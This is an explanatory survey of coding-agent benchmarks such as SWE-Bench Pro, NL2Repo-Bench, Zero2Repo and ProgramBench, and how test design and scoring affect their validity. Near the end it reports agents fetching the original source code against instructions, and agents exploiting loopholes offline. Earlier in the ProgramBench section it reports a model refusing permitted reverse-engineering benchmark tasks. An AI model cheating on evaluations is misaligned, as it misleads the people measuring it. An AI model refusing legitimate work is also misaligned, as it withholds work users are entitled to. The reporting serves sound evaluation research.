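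| Correct solutions | Correct but rejected | Wrong but accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 18 | 26 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 90 | 18 | 2 | 74 |

The errors cancel only for the agent with 50 correct solutions. The weakest agent scores much higher than it should and the strongest much lower, so the true gap of 80 points between them shrinks to 48. With different error rates, the errors would cancel at a different number of correct solutions, but still at only one.

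Even for the agent whose score is right, 10 of the 50 passing solutions are wrong and 10 of the 50 failing ones are correct. These errors cancel out in the score, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether a particular patch works.

The rates can also differ between agents. If the strongest agent remembered the developers' choices from its training data, it would not lose the 18 valid solutions that the tests reject, and it would score 92 instead of 74 without being more skilled. Over-strict tests matter most near the top of a leaderboard, because better agents produce more correct solutions for the tests to reject and fewer wrong ones to accept.

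### How much a task should say

When a test checks a detail that the task description leaves out, it partly measures whether the agent guessed the developers' choice. Adding the detail to the description would fix this, but a description that specified every such detail would no longer resemble what a developer would receive.

SWE-Bench Pro already tended to give detailed instructions. One of its tasks is to add Google Books as a source of information for Open Library. Snorkel AI cites it as an example of over-specification, counting 6,008 characters and about 39 code symbols in the instruction. The requirements specify the file and the list to which `"google_books"` must be added, and the two conditions under which the program should consult the new source. The interface lists the new functions and classes with their inputs and outputs. The agent still has to write the code, but much of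 the design is already done.

When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and the interface, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives. That must be part of the cause, but the agent also had less information about what to build, so some of the drop may reflect a harder task.

How much detail a problem statement should include depends on what the benchmark is for. A long statement is fair if the benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce a program's behaviour, since nobody can match details they don't know about. A benchmark of ordinary development work needs short requests, so its tests have to accept any choice the agent makes about details the request doesn't specify.

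DeepSWE, the benchmark that Artificial Analysis adopted instead, takes the second course. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a newsletter article, its 113 tasks have brief prompts, and people wrote both the problems and the tests for the benchmark. *TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing coding benchmarks, classifies 29 of the prompts (25.7%) as underspecified because they omit a requirement that most of the models with passing solutions also skipped. Since those solutions passed, DeepSWE's own tests did not enforce the missing requirements. Adding tests for them could make the benchmark too strict.

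### Scale AI's corrected release

Scale AI responded in October 2026 with *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a joint project with Reflection AI. It repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests check something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
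| The instruction gives away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading software or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 affected tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but this figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30% because nearly half of those tasks needed only changes to grading files or a note about the environment. The faults closest to OpenAI's categories are unstated requirements, contradictions and inadequate tests, which affect 190 tasks, or 26%. This is close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent review, although the two lists may not contain the same tasks.

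The engineers required each instruction to state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the developers implemented it. They never changed a test to suit an instruction, and they discarded the task if the test itself was at fault. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from each corrected instruction alone. The correction went into the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

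The new instruction for the vuls task says to remove the `.app` ending. No system had solved the original version, but all five systems tested on the new one solved it. The tests were the same, so the earlier attempts had failed because the original instruction left out that sentence.

Claude Opus 5 failed four tasks on the whole set, scoring 99.4%. The lowest-scoring system listed, Claude Haiku 5.5, reached 87.2%. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. They blocked access to GitHub during the runs but acknowledge that models may have memorised the fixes.

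A score of 99.4% is not evidence that 99.4% of the patches behave like the developers' own. The engineers mostly dealt with weak tests by discarding the tasks that had them. One discarded task came from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Its tests covered only the error cases of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. The auditors looked for such gaps by reading the tests and the reference patch. This is less likely to reveal a subtle difference than running two patches side by side, as PatchDiff does.

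### Loosening the tests

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, take the opposite approach and change the tests. They first had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and decide whether every correct fix a competent developer might reasonably write would pass. They counted a task as over-strict only if both models answered no.

On 206 tasks with known answers, the pair flagged 89% of the over-strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. They flagged 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 23% of SWE-bench Verified. The Pro figure is less certain because the 4% error rate was measured only on fair tasks from Verified.

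One flagged task, django-16667, concerns a form that crashes when someone enters a very large year. The issue specifies only that the form should not crash, but the test requires the exact result `0-0-0`. A fix that returns the date as entered, as the form already does with other invalid dates, would fail the test.

Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the flagged Verified tests to accept other reasonable fixes. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, 61% passed the new versions. But loosening any test lets more patches through, and when Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of those patches came from five tasks. In four of these tasks, the patches Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% may therefore include some wrong patches. For instance, one rewritten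 pylint test would accept a made-up file path as long as it named the program.

Repairing the instruction avoids this risk but makes the task longer and easier. Snorkel AI's validation agent avoids relying on fixed names by writing tests to fit each submission, but its judgement can introduce errors. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) checks both for valid solutions that are rejected and for invalid ones that are accepted. Engineers wrote 100 new tasks with a median description length of 148 words. Nearly half come with control patches, some of them valid alternatives and others lazy or deliberately deceptive, and the grader has to classify them all correctly before release. The controls can't cover every solution, but they test the grader on more than the reference patch.

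### Publishing the audit with the score

Ganhotra's article, published in November 2026, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for every benchmark. The publisher would report, alongside a score, how human reviewers checked the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what precautions the publisher took against leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The publisher would also give a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal test without disclosing what the test contained or how anyone had checked it.

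OpenAI published the totals from its audit but not its verdict on each task, so other researchers could not remove the tasks it had judged broken. *One to More, More to One* (2026) made a cleaned set of 618 tasks, excluding only those with published evidence against them. Of the 113 exclusions, only one was based on OpenAI's audit, and the other 112 were based on a separate audit that had released its results task by task.

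Publishing everything, however, would reveal the unstated details that the tests require, and later models may learn these answers in training. As a compromise, Pigott releases 24 of the 100 tasks with their graders and results and keeps the other 76 private. Outsiders can inspect the graders for the 24 tasks, but they have to trust Pigott about the rest.

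## Building a library from a written description: Commit0, NL2Repo-Bench and Zero2Repo

In a SWE-bench task, the developers have already written almost all the code that the tests run, and the agent changes a few lines of it. In other benchmarks, the agent has to write the whole program, so every test checks the agent's own work. Most of these programs are *libraries*, collections of functions that other programs call.

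For a library, the domain D consists of the calls that other programs can make, and obs consists of the results and errors they get back. An equivalent library needs the same public function names as the original so that those programs can call it, but it does not need the same files or internal helper functions. The original unit tests often rely on those files and helpers, because the developers wrote the tests for their own code.

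### Commit0 empties the functions of real libraries

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Commit0*, took 54 Python libraries and removed most of their code. They treated a function as public if it had a *docstring*, a short description inside the code. They kept the names, inputs and docstrings of public functions but deleted the rest, and they removed all other functions completely. The library function from earlier would look like this:

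```
def late_fee(days):
    """Return the fee for a book this many days overdue."""
    pass
```

In Python, `pass` is a statement that does nothing. The agent receives the emptied files, the library's documentation and the original developers' unit tests, which it can run any number of times. Its score is the share of those tests that its code passes.

No agent tested on Commit0 in 2024 completed a whole library. The best one, OpenHands, passed 43% of the tests on a subset of 16 smaller libraries and 15% on all 54. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run in the researchers' own scaffold, passed 29% on the smaller set. Agents can see the tests, so passing them is weaker evidence that a library handles other inputs correctly than passing hidden tests would be.

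### One missing name and 36 failed tests

One of the 54 libraries, portalocker, locks files so that two programs cannot write to the same file at once. Before running any of its 36 tests, the testing tool loads a shared setup file, which in turn loads the library. Two lines in these files depend on how the library is organised:

```
Tests' setup file:       from portalocker import utils
Library's first file:    lock = portalocker.lock
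```

The first line needs a part of the library called `utils`. The second needs a function called `lock` in an inner file that is also called `portalocker`. Commit0 had deleted this function, presumably because it had no docstring. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues had an agent fill in only the gaps marked with `pass`. The agent found none in the inner file and left it unchanged. The setup file then failed to load, so every test failed before any locking was attempted.

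That result was fair, since a file-locking library without a `lock` function is useless. The line that requires `utils` is harder to defend. If an agent built the library from scratch, implemented locking correctly, and put the code in a file called `locking.py`, the setup file would still fail to load, even though a program that only calls `portalocker.lock` would work just as well.

A test from outside could check the same behaviour by starting two programs. One locks a file through `portalocker.lock`, and the other tries to take the same lock without waiting. The second program's attempt should fail, then succeed when repeated after the first program has finished. This test needs only one public name and works wherever the library's code is stored.

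A benchmark that reuses the original tests has to give the agent names like `utils`. Part of the score then depends on whether the agent reproduced the original library's internal structure.

### NL2Repo-Bench starts from an empty folder

For each of 104 Python libraries, *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent an empty folder and a single document. It grades the agent's work with the original project's tests, which the agent never sees, so the document has to mention everything the tests call. Annotators run a program that lists every class, function and constant in the original, with its inputs and the file that contains it. They then describe each entry and add a map of all the project's folders except the tests. The documents average 18,800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

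The benchmark gives the agent no ready-made files, but the document does list the function names and their inputs, even though the researchers say the benchmark has "no scaffolding or signatures". *Repo0* (2026), a paper on generating repositories, points out that both Commit0 and NL2Repo-Bench give the agent the original library's architecture, so the agent has to write all the code but makes few of the design decisions.

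The score is the average share of tests passed. In December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 40.2% but passed every test for only three of the 104 libraries. GPT-5 scored 21.7%, partly because it often stopped to wait for a user's reply. Common failures included missing files and functions that took different inputs from those the tests supplied.

When the researchers also showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 the tests, its score rose to 59.4% and it completed 18 libraries. Some of this gain probably came from the tests clarifying names and details that the document left unclear. But the tests also help an agent find ordinary mistakes, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

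Scores have since risen a great deal. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026) reports scores of 75.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Complete passes are still uncommon. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on NL2Repo-Bench without internet access. Claude Opus 5 passed every test for 22.1% of the libraries, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 7.7%.

Ding, Bi and colleagues suspect that unclear documents and over-strict tests make many of these tasks impossible. For their benchmark, E2E-SWE, engineers worked with a language model to write new tests that use only public interfaces, along with a description of every behaviour tested. Claude Opus 5 passed all the tests for 67.7% of the benchmark's 186 tasks, even though the original projects are larger than those in NL2Repo-Bench. This supports their suspicion but does not prove it, because a small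 test suite is easier to pass completely. The median E2E-SWE task has 38 tests, whereas many of the original test suites in Commit0 have hundreds.

### Zero2Repo tests only the public interface

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also replaced the original tests. The benchmark, published in October, has 17 tasks, nine in Python and the rest in TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Zig. The agent has to deliver a package that works with the usual tools of its language and includes any files users would need to build or install it.

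The agent receives two documents. The first describes the required behaviour, including boundary cases and errors. The second, called the Interface Contract, lists the names, inputs, results and error types that a user of the software would see. The agent decides how to organise everything else.

The researchers renamed the projects to make the originals harder to recognise. For example, tomli, a library that reads settings files in the TOML format, became Tomlparse. Models may still recognise it, and the researchers deliberately took the first 11 tasks from well-known projects. Because of the new names, even a perfect solution could not directly replace the original, since a program that imports `tomli` would not find `tomlparse`. The two can be equivalent only if obs and D are defined to treat the old and new names as the same.

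Language models rewrote the projects' tests so that they use only what the Interface Contract lists. One test concerns numbers such as 0.1, which computers normally store as a close approximation. A caller who needs the exact value can tell Tomlparse to use Python's `Decimal` type instead:

```
tomlparse.loads("x = 0.1", parse_float=Decimal)
```

The test checks that the result for `x` is exactly `Decimal("0.1")` and that whole numbers remain ordinary integers. An agent can pass with any internal design, but it has to copy some of tomli's peculiarities. For example, if the caller's conversion function returns a list, the library has to raise a `ValueError` rather than its usual error for invalid TOML. The documents state this rule, so the agent doesn't have to guess it.

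Before releasing a task, Yang and colleagues checked that an adapted version of the original passed all the tests. They also planted faults in working solutions and checked that the tests rejected them. These checks exposed several weaknesses, including a test suite that accepted a program performing input and output despite a stated rule against it.

The agent has two hours and cannot see the tests. When it submits, a script copies its work into a fresh container and runs the tests there. The agent gets a point only if every test passes.

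The researchers tried 18 combinations of model and scaffold. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 tasks in the Codex scaffold and 12 in OpenCode. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in OpenCode and 11 in Claude Code. Each combination ran each task only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Of the 306 runs, 172 failed. In 51 of these, the tests never produced a complete result, usually because the agent ran out of time or submitted nothing. Among the other 121 failed runs, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests, and one passed 387 of 388. No agent solved the task of writing navigation software in C, although the best attempt passed 316 of 320 tests.

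### A share of the tests or all of them

The same work can look nearly finished or mostly unsuccessful, depending on what earns a point. In the table, the Zero2Repo averages come from its published per-task results, and the two figures for Claude Opus 5 come from different studies.

| Benchmark | Model | Average share of tests passed | Tasks with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.2% | 2.9% |
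| NL2Repo-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 75.3% | 22.1% |
| Zero2Repo | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 95.6% | 41.2% |
| Zero2Repo | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 99.8% | 88.2% |

Complete applications show a similar gap. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had an agent use 17 finished web products through a browser, following 544 test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds passed every plan.

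A few failed tests can matter a great deal when many programs depend on a library. GPT-6 Astra's version of js-yaml, a library that reads and writes another settings format, passed 505 of 507 tests in Codex. Suppose each test represents one behaviour, so that a share f = 2/507 of the behaviours is wrong, and another program relies on 50 behaviours picked at random. The chance that it avoids both faults is

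(1 − f)^50 ≈ 82%

About 18% of such programs would therefore run into a fault. Real programs do not pick at random, however. A fault in the main reading function could affect every user, while one in an obscure option may affect almost nobody, even though the share of tests passed is the same.

The share of tests passed also depends on how the test writers divided the tests among the library's features, as Ding, Bi and colleagues point out. If there are twenty tests for reading dates and one for saving files, a library that cannot save anything could still pass 95% of them. In the portalocker experiment, by contrast, one missing function brought the share down to zero, regardless of what else in the library worked.

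Requiring every test to pass avoids these problems, but then a single unfair test can make a correct program fail the whole task. If each of the 388 tests in the near miss above had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of rejecting a correct program, such a program would pass them all only 68% of the time. Yang and colleagues did not trace individual failures to their causes, so some of the near misses may be correct programs that failed an unfair test.

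Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *NL2Repo-Pro* that the share of tests passed can overstate how much of a library works, and that a single verdict on the whole library gives no credit for the parts that do work. Their 150 tasks describe each library feature by feature. A user who needs only some of the features would find results for each feature more useful than one overall score.

### Can agents check their own rebuilds?

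An agent that wrote good enough tests could find its last few mistakes before submitting. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents write such tests. It used 165 command-line applications from ProgramBench, which grades programs with behavioural tests. For each application, an agent received a detailed specification and had to write a complete test suite without seeing the original program.

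To measure the strength of a suite, the researchers made an average of 74 *mutants* per application, which are copies of the original program with a planted fault. Each mutant breaks one requirement:

1. A coding agent writes the specification from the benchmark's own tests, the reference tests, and divides it into sections.
2. The researchers' software picks six reference tests for each section.
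3. For each of these tests, a coding agent changes the original program so that it violates a requirement in the section and fails the test.
4. The software keeps the three best mutants per section, preferring those that few other tests catch. An agent then edits them where necessary to remove unrelated faults.
5. The researchers discard a mutant if its intended test does not catch it or if more than 20% of the other tests do.

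As a result, the faults are very specific. Most mutants (73%) fail exactly one reference test, although the median application has 679. The agents were also told to change the program's logic, not just its response to the values in one test. In hostctl, which manages a computer's list of website addresses, one mutant keeps only the first of three addresses, whatever they are.

The researchers also had each model build the application from the same specification.

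| Model | Planted faults that its tests caught | Its tests that the original program passed | Reference tests that its own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

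On average, the models' programs passed 82% of the reference tests, but no model's test suites had a mutation score above 60%. Most of the tests the models wrote were correct, but the suites left too much unchecked.

One example comes from ast-grep, a program that searches source code for patterns. Its `run` command accepts several files, and one mutant ignores the second. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault with a two-file test, but GPT-5.6 Sol missed it because it tested the command with only one file. Another mutant creates a script for the wrong command-line program. Claude Opus 5 requested that script but checked only that it was long and mentioned the right commands, so the faulty version passed.

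Access to the original program hardly improved the tests' ability to detect faults. When GPT-5.6 Sol could run the program while writing tests, the share of correct tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The original can supply the right output for any input, but the agent still has to think of an input that would expose the fault. Differential testing has the same limitation.

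Claude Opus 5 might find more or less than 55.5% of its own mistakes. Egashira and colleagues deliberately planted narrow faults, and many real mistakes are easier to catch because they affect more of a program. But an agent may also repeat a misunderstanding in its tests. If it thinks the late fee starts on day 30 instead of day 31, it may write `days >= 30` in the program and a test that expects a fee on day 30. The program would pass that test and still be wrong. The experiment could not measure this effect because the agents' tests had to find faults planted by someone else.

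Tests from a different model might catch some of these misunderstandings, but the models tend to miss the same faults. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 54% of the mutants, and adding the tests from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to only 59%. The specifications were also unusually thorough. On 30 applications with extensive documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score was 25.5% with the researchers' specification and 4.0% with the developers' own documentation.

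## ProgramBench: rebuilding a program from its executable

In the benchmarks described so far, the agent learns the required behaviour from a written description, and descriptions leave gaps. Yang and colleagues at Meta, Stanford and Harvard took a different approach in ProgramBench, released in May 2026. There, the agent gets an *executable*, a finished program in the form that a computer runs, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. It can run the executable on any input but cannot read the file. It also has the user documentation, but no source code and no internet access.

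An agent can run the executable to learn details that a description leaves out. For example, the library's late-fee program starts charging on a different day from the one in the printed rules. An agent could enter 30, see a fee of 0 and copy that behavior, but it will discover the bug only if it thinks to try 30.

The agent picks the programming language and the design, and has up to 1,000 steps and six hours. It submits source code and a script to compile it. Hidden behavioural tests then run the new program and check what it prints, its exit code and the files it creates. A task counts as *resolved* if every test passes, and as *almost resolved* if at least 95% do.

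The 200 tasks come from open-source projects, mostly written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The smallest is pingu, a 212-line variant of the network command `ping`, and the largest include the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The median project has 8,635 lines of code. The tasks have 248,853 tests in total, with a median of 770 per task and a range from 224 to 14,645.

### From a project to a task

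An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 did most of the construction:

1. **Compile the reference.** The agent works out how to compile the project and records the commands in a script.
2. **Write tests.** It reads the source code, the documentation and any existing tests, runs the program on varied inputs, and turns what it observes into tests. It keeps measuring line coverage and writes more tests for lines that no test has reached.
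3. **Revise weak tests.** An automatic checker flags tests that accept too much, such as those that look only at the exit code. The agent rewrites them, along with any test that the reference fails.
4. **Discard bad tests.** The software removes every test that the reference does not pass consistently, and every test that a dummy program passes.
5. **Strip the source.** A fresh container receives only the executable, the user documentation and files that an agent could not easily make for itself, such as sample images.

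The fresh container solved a problem with an earlier version, in which the agent that compiled the program then deleted the source code from the same container. That agent often missed leftover files, and the agents attempting the task found clues in them about the original code.

Measuring coverage greatly increased the number of tests. The agent wrote an average of 28 tests per task when asked only for a comprehensive test suite, and 52 when asked separately for tests of six kinds of behaviour. With coverage measurements, the median was 750. About a fifth of the final tests come from the projects' own test suites.

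### How much the tests check

In a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests executed an average of 79.7% of the source lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. Many of the developers' suites consist mainly of unit tests, so Yang and colleagues also made a stricter comparison on 12 projects that have a dedicated behavioural suite. For these, the paper reports averages of 62.2% for the generated tests and 66.1% for the developers', although the 12 individual results for the generated tests average 64.5%. The generated tests covered more lines than the developers' on six projects and were more than ten percentage points lower on four.

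The lowest figure is for doxygen, which produces documentation from source code. The generated tests executed only 13% of its lines, so a rebuild could leave out whatever the other 87% do and still pass every test.

Coverage shows only that a line ran, so the researchers also measured the share of tests that a dummy program could pass. The checker for weak tests cut this share from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the last filter cut it to zero. The stronger tests lowered four models' pass rates by 20 to 30 percentage points without changing their ranking. Still, rejecting a dummy program is much easier than catching a small fault. TestSuiteBench includes only planted faults that at least one of these tests had caught, so it can't show how many small faults the tests miss.

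The example tests in the paper vary in strictness. One gives the database program DuckDB this table and asks for the names of people with a value above 150:

```
id,name,value
1,Alice,100
2,Bob,200
```

The test passes if the program exits normally and its output contains "Bob" but not "Alice". A rebuild that printed "Bob" in the wrong layout would pass, even though the checker is meant to flag matches of fewer than 15 characters.

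Another test has the compression program zstd compress a file and verify the result, then damages one byte and checks that zstd detects the change. A program that compressed nothing and only added a *checksum*, a number calculated from a file's contents to reveal later changes, would pass this test alone. A much stricter FFmpeg test sends a sound file through the program and requires a byte-for-byte identical copy. The observable result, obs in the definition of equivalence, therefore differs from test to test.

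Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a program that passes the tests may still diverge from the original on untested inputs. If the tests are fair, the share of resolved tasks is an upper limit on the share of equivalent programs, because every equivalent program passes and some others may too. Yang and colleagues, however, call their evaluation a "lower bound" on correctness.

### Scores since May 2026

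None of the nine models in the original study resolved any task. The table shows the five that passed the most tests on average, with tasks grouped by how much code the original program has and how many outside packages it relies on.

| Model | Tests passed, 28 easy tasks | Tests passed, 143 medium tasks | Tests passed, 29 hard tasks | Tests passed, all tasks | Almost resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
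| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 53.3% | 24.7% | 52.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8% | 52.1% | 25.0% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.1% | 48.8% | 28.6% | 48.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.9% | 39.9% | 18.0% | 38.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% | 37.7% | 17.8% | 36.6% | 0% |

In 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, the agents submitted their work before running out of time, although the median run passed only 32% of the tests. They could have kept comparing their programs with the originals, but they either stopped looking for differences or looked in the wrong places. GPT-5.4 averaged only 16 steps per task.

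The score of zero resolved tasks stood for less than a week. By 11 May, the benchmark's leaderboard showed one resolved task for GPT-5.5 at each of its two highest effort settings, with 13.5% of tasks almost resolved at the highest. In *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, Lieret (2026) notes that the two runs solved the same task, one in C and the other in Python.

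The share of resolved tasks had risen further by the autumn. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model, released in September, resolved 14 of the 200 tasks (7.0%). GPT-5.5's 13.5% counts almost resolved tasks and comes from a separate run, so the lower figure does not represent a decline.

Some scores may mix the work of several models. Fable 5.1 often refuses tasks that resemble hacking, so Vals AI let Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 take over the requests it refused. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, a chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. Its score may therefore largely reflect the work of Claude Opus 4.8, which took over refused requests. The benchmark's instructions describe the work as "reverse-engineering", which might be what triggers the safeguards.

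### Resolved and almost resolved

Passing all of a task's tests is much harder than passing 95% of them. If a rebuilt program has a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, its chance of passing all n tests is 0.999^n, which falls exponentially as the number of tests grows.

| Tests in the task | Failures allowed for "almost resolved" | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
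| 224 (fewest) | 11 | 80% |
| 770 (median) | 38 | 46% |
| 14,645 (most) | 732 | about 1 in 2 million |

In all three cases, the program would almost certainly count as "almost resolved", but on the median task it would be fully resolved less than half the time. Even programs with very few faults can therefore produce a high rate of almost resolved tasks and a low rate of resolved ones.

Real tests are not independent, which makes complete passes more likely. If the 770 tests came in 77 groups of ten that always passed or failed together, the same program would pass them all 93% of the time.

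In the notes to their leaderboard, Yang and colleagues defend requiring a program to pass every test. They say the average share of tests passed would be "extremely misleading" because every task includes very easy tests, such as whether the program prints its help text. Even a 99% threshold would allow more than a hundred failures in the largest suites, and a single failure can indicate a serious fault. In the discussion below the essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, one reader argued that an all-or-nothing threshold hides gradual progress and that the full distribution of pass rates would be more useful.

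The reader is right about measuring progress, but only the strict measure is relevant to functional equivalence. A program with 38 known differences from the original is not equivalent to it, though it may be good enough for someone who never uses the affected features.

### Behaviour that an agent might never find

Yang and colleagues say that every task is solvable by design, because the agent can run the original program on any input and that program passes all the tests. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objects that being able to observe a behaviour is not enough if the agent has no reason to look for it. In the extreme case, a program behaves normally until someone enters a secret phrase. The agent could observe the effect by typing the phrase, but it would never guess what to type.

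The essay's real example is seqtk, a toolkit for files of genetic sequences. The tests cover two seqtk commands, including `kfreq`, that are missing from the documentation the agent receives. This contradicts the paper's audit of all 200 tasks, which found no test that used an undocumented command or option. The audit missed these two commands unless seqtk reveals them in some other way, such as in an error message.

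A test that requires finding a hidden command like `kfreq` mostly measures persistence in guessing. An agent could, in principle, find the command by brute force, since trying all of the roughly 11.9 million five-letter names at a thousand per second would take 3.3 hours, which is within the time limit. But the agent would need a reason to suspect that a hidden command existed, and would then have to work out what it does.

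Whether the test is fair depends on D, the set of inputs on which the two programs should agree. If D contains everything a user could type, a rebuild without `kfreq` is not equivalent to seqtk and the test rightly rejects it, but if D contains only documented uses, the test is too strict. Yang and colleagues choose the wider set, treating all consistent, observable behaviour as part of the specification, because they found that people could not agree on which details matter. For example, the eighth decimal place is irrelevant to many programs but matters in one that calculates a satellite's path. The researchers identified five programs in which such numerical details could plausibly affect the output, and found no tests that depended on them.

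A commenter on the essay raised another concern, that about 10% of the tests in one task were labeled as having failed on the original program. The same label marks these tests as ignored, and discarding such tests is one of the steps in building the benchmark, so the concern is less serious than it sounds. The labels do show that the agent often wrote tests that the original program could not pass reliably.

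### Why agents miss documented features

Thin documentation makes exploration harder even when none of the program's behavior is hidden. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of gomplate, which fills in text templates. Given `the answer is: {{ mul 6 7 }}`, gomplate replaces the part in braces with 42. It has a large library of functions for calculations, network addresses, encryption and much else, but its introductory document has three examples like this one and refers readers to a website for the details. An agent without internet access cannot open that website.

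Yet in the failures that Chen and colleagues traced, the models had already found the information they needed. GPT-5.5 obtained the full list of function groups at its fourth step. It never mentioned six of the groups again and left them out of its program, which therefore failed 126 tests. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read that the function `Seq` takes whole numbers and returns a list of whole numbers. More than 50 steps later, it wrote a version without those types, then repeated the mistake through five revisions. The final program failed 25 of the 43 tests that involve `Seq`.

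To prevent such lapses, Chen and colleagues divide the work between two agents. The first only explores the original program. It tries extreme values, provokes errors, combines options, and compares the output for similar inputs to work out the output format. It records its findings in a specification, with sections on topics such as error messages and special cases. The second agent writes the new program from that specification, and can still run the original when something is unclear. Across four models, this raised the share of tests passed by between 6.9% and 21.3%.

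The improvement suggests that the basic scaffold limited the models and that the May scores understated their ability. The higher early scores on MirrorCode, a similar benchmark with larger budgets, suggest the same. Neither result shows that every ProgramBench task is possible. Yang and colleagues did not have people attempt the tasks, and only estimate that an average one would take an individual or a team days, weeks or even months.

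### Other ways to choose the tests

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* proposes giving more weight to tests of important features and testing whether other software still works when it uses the rebuilt program. The second idea would bring the tested inputs closer to those in real use, but would miss faults in features the chosen software does not use.

A commenter suggests testing equivalence more directly by giving a language model the source code of both programs and having it search for an input on which they differ. SWE-Proof used an auditor of this kind for small patches. The search is harder for a whole program because a difference could be anywhere in the code, but a model that could read both versions would not have to guess at hidden commands.

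Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* keeps the original format and tries to improve how the tasks are built. After auditing the released tasks, Vetto built a set of 50 with extra safeguards against duplicated tests, faulty environments, unfair requirements and opportunities to cheat. Up to 15 separate attempts by five models contribute tests for each program, and a later stage removes tests that repeat or overlap with others. Agents then look for problems, such as leaked information about the original code, and other agents repair them. People handle unclear cases and make the final decisions.

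Duplicated tests affect some measures more than others. If a program passes 99 of 100 different tests, but the suite contains ten copies of the one it fails, its score drops from 99% to 91% and it no longer counts as almost resolved. Ten copies of an easy test would raise the score instead. Duplicates don't change the count of resolved tasks, because a program that passes a test also passes its copies, but they do weaken the evidence that a resolved task provides.

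Partial scores matter to Vetto because it also wants its tasks to be useful for training models, with each passed test earning a small reward. It does not want most of that reward to come from copying a "shallow interface". Yang and colleagues also warned about easy tests, but they responded by reporting resolved tasks, whereas Vetto changed the tests.

### Looking up the original code

The original source code is public, so an agent with internet access can fetch it. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to look up the code or submit a disguised copy of the original program. Nine language-model judges then read the record of each run, and a run counted as cheating if at least five found a violation.

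The judges flagged 1% of GPT-5 mini's runs, 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. For the last three models, looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the flagged runs. These percentages are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks. They often disagreed about whether an agent may read the code of outside packages that the original program uses. In unflagged runs, internet access did not raise scores dramatically, and the researchers decided that blocking access was simpler than policing how agents used it.

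Blocking the internet does not prevent all cheating. According to Snorkel AI (2026), the ProgramBench team later described agents exploiting loopholes while offline. Some scores may therefore include tasks that an agent did not solve as intended.

An agent can also remember code from its training. Yang and colleagues assume that all the models had seen the original projects, but this did not worry them in May, when scores were close to zero. They also tested the models by requiring a different programming language from the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed.

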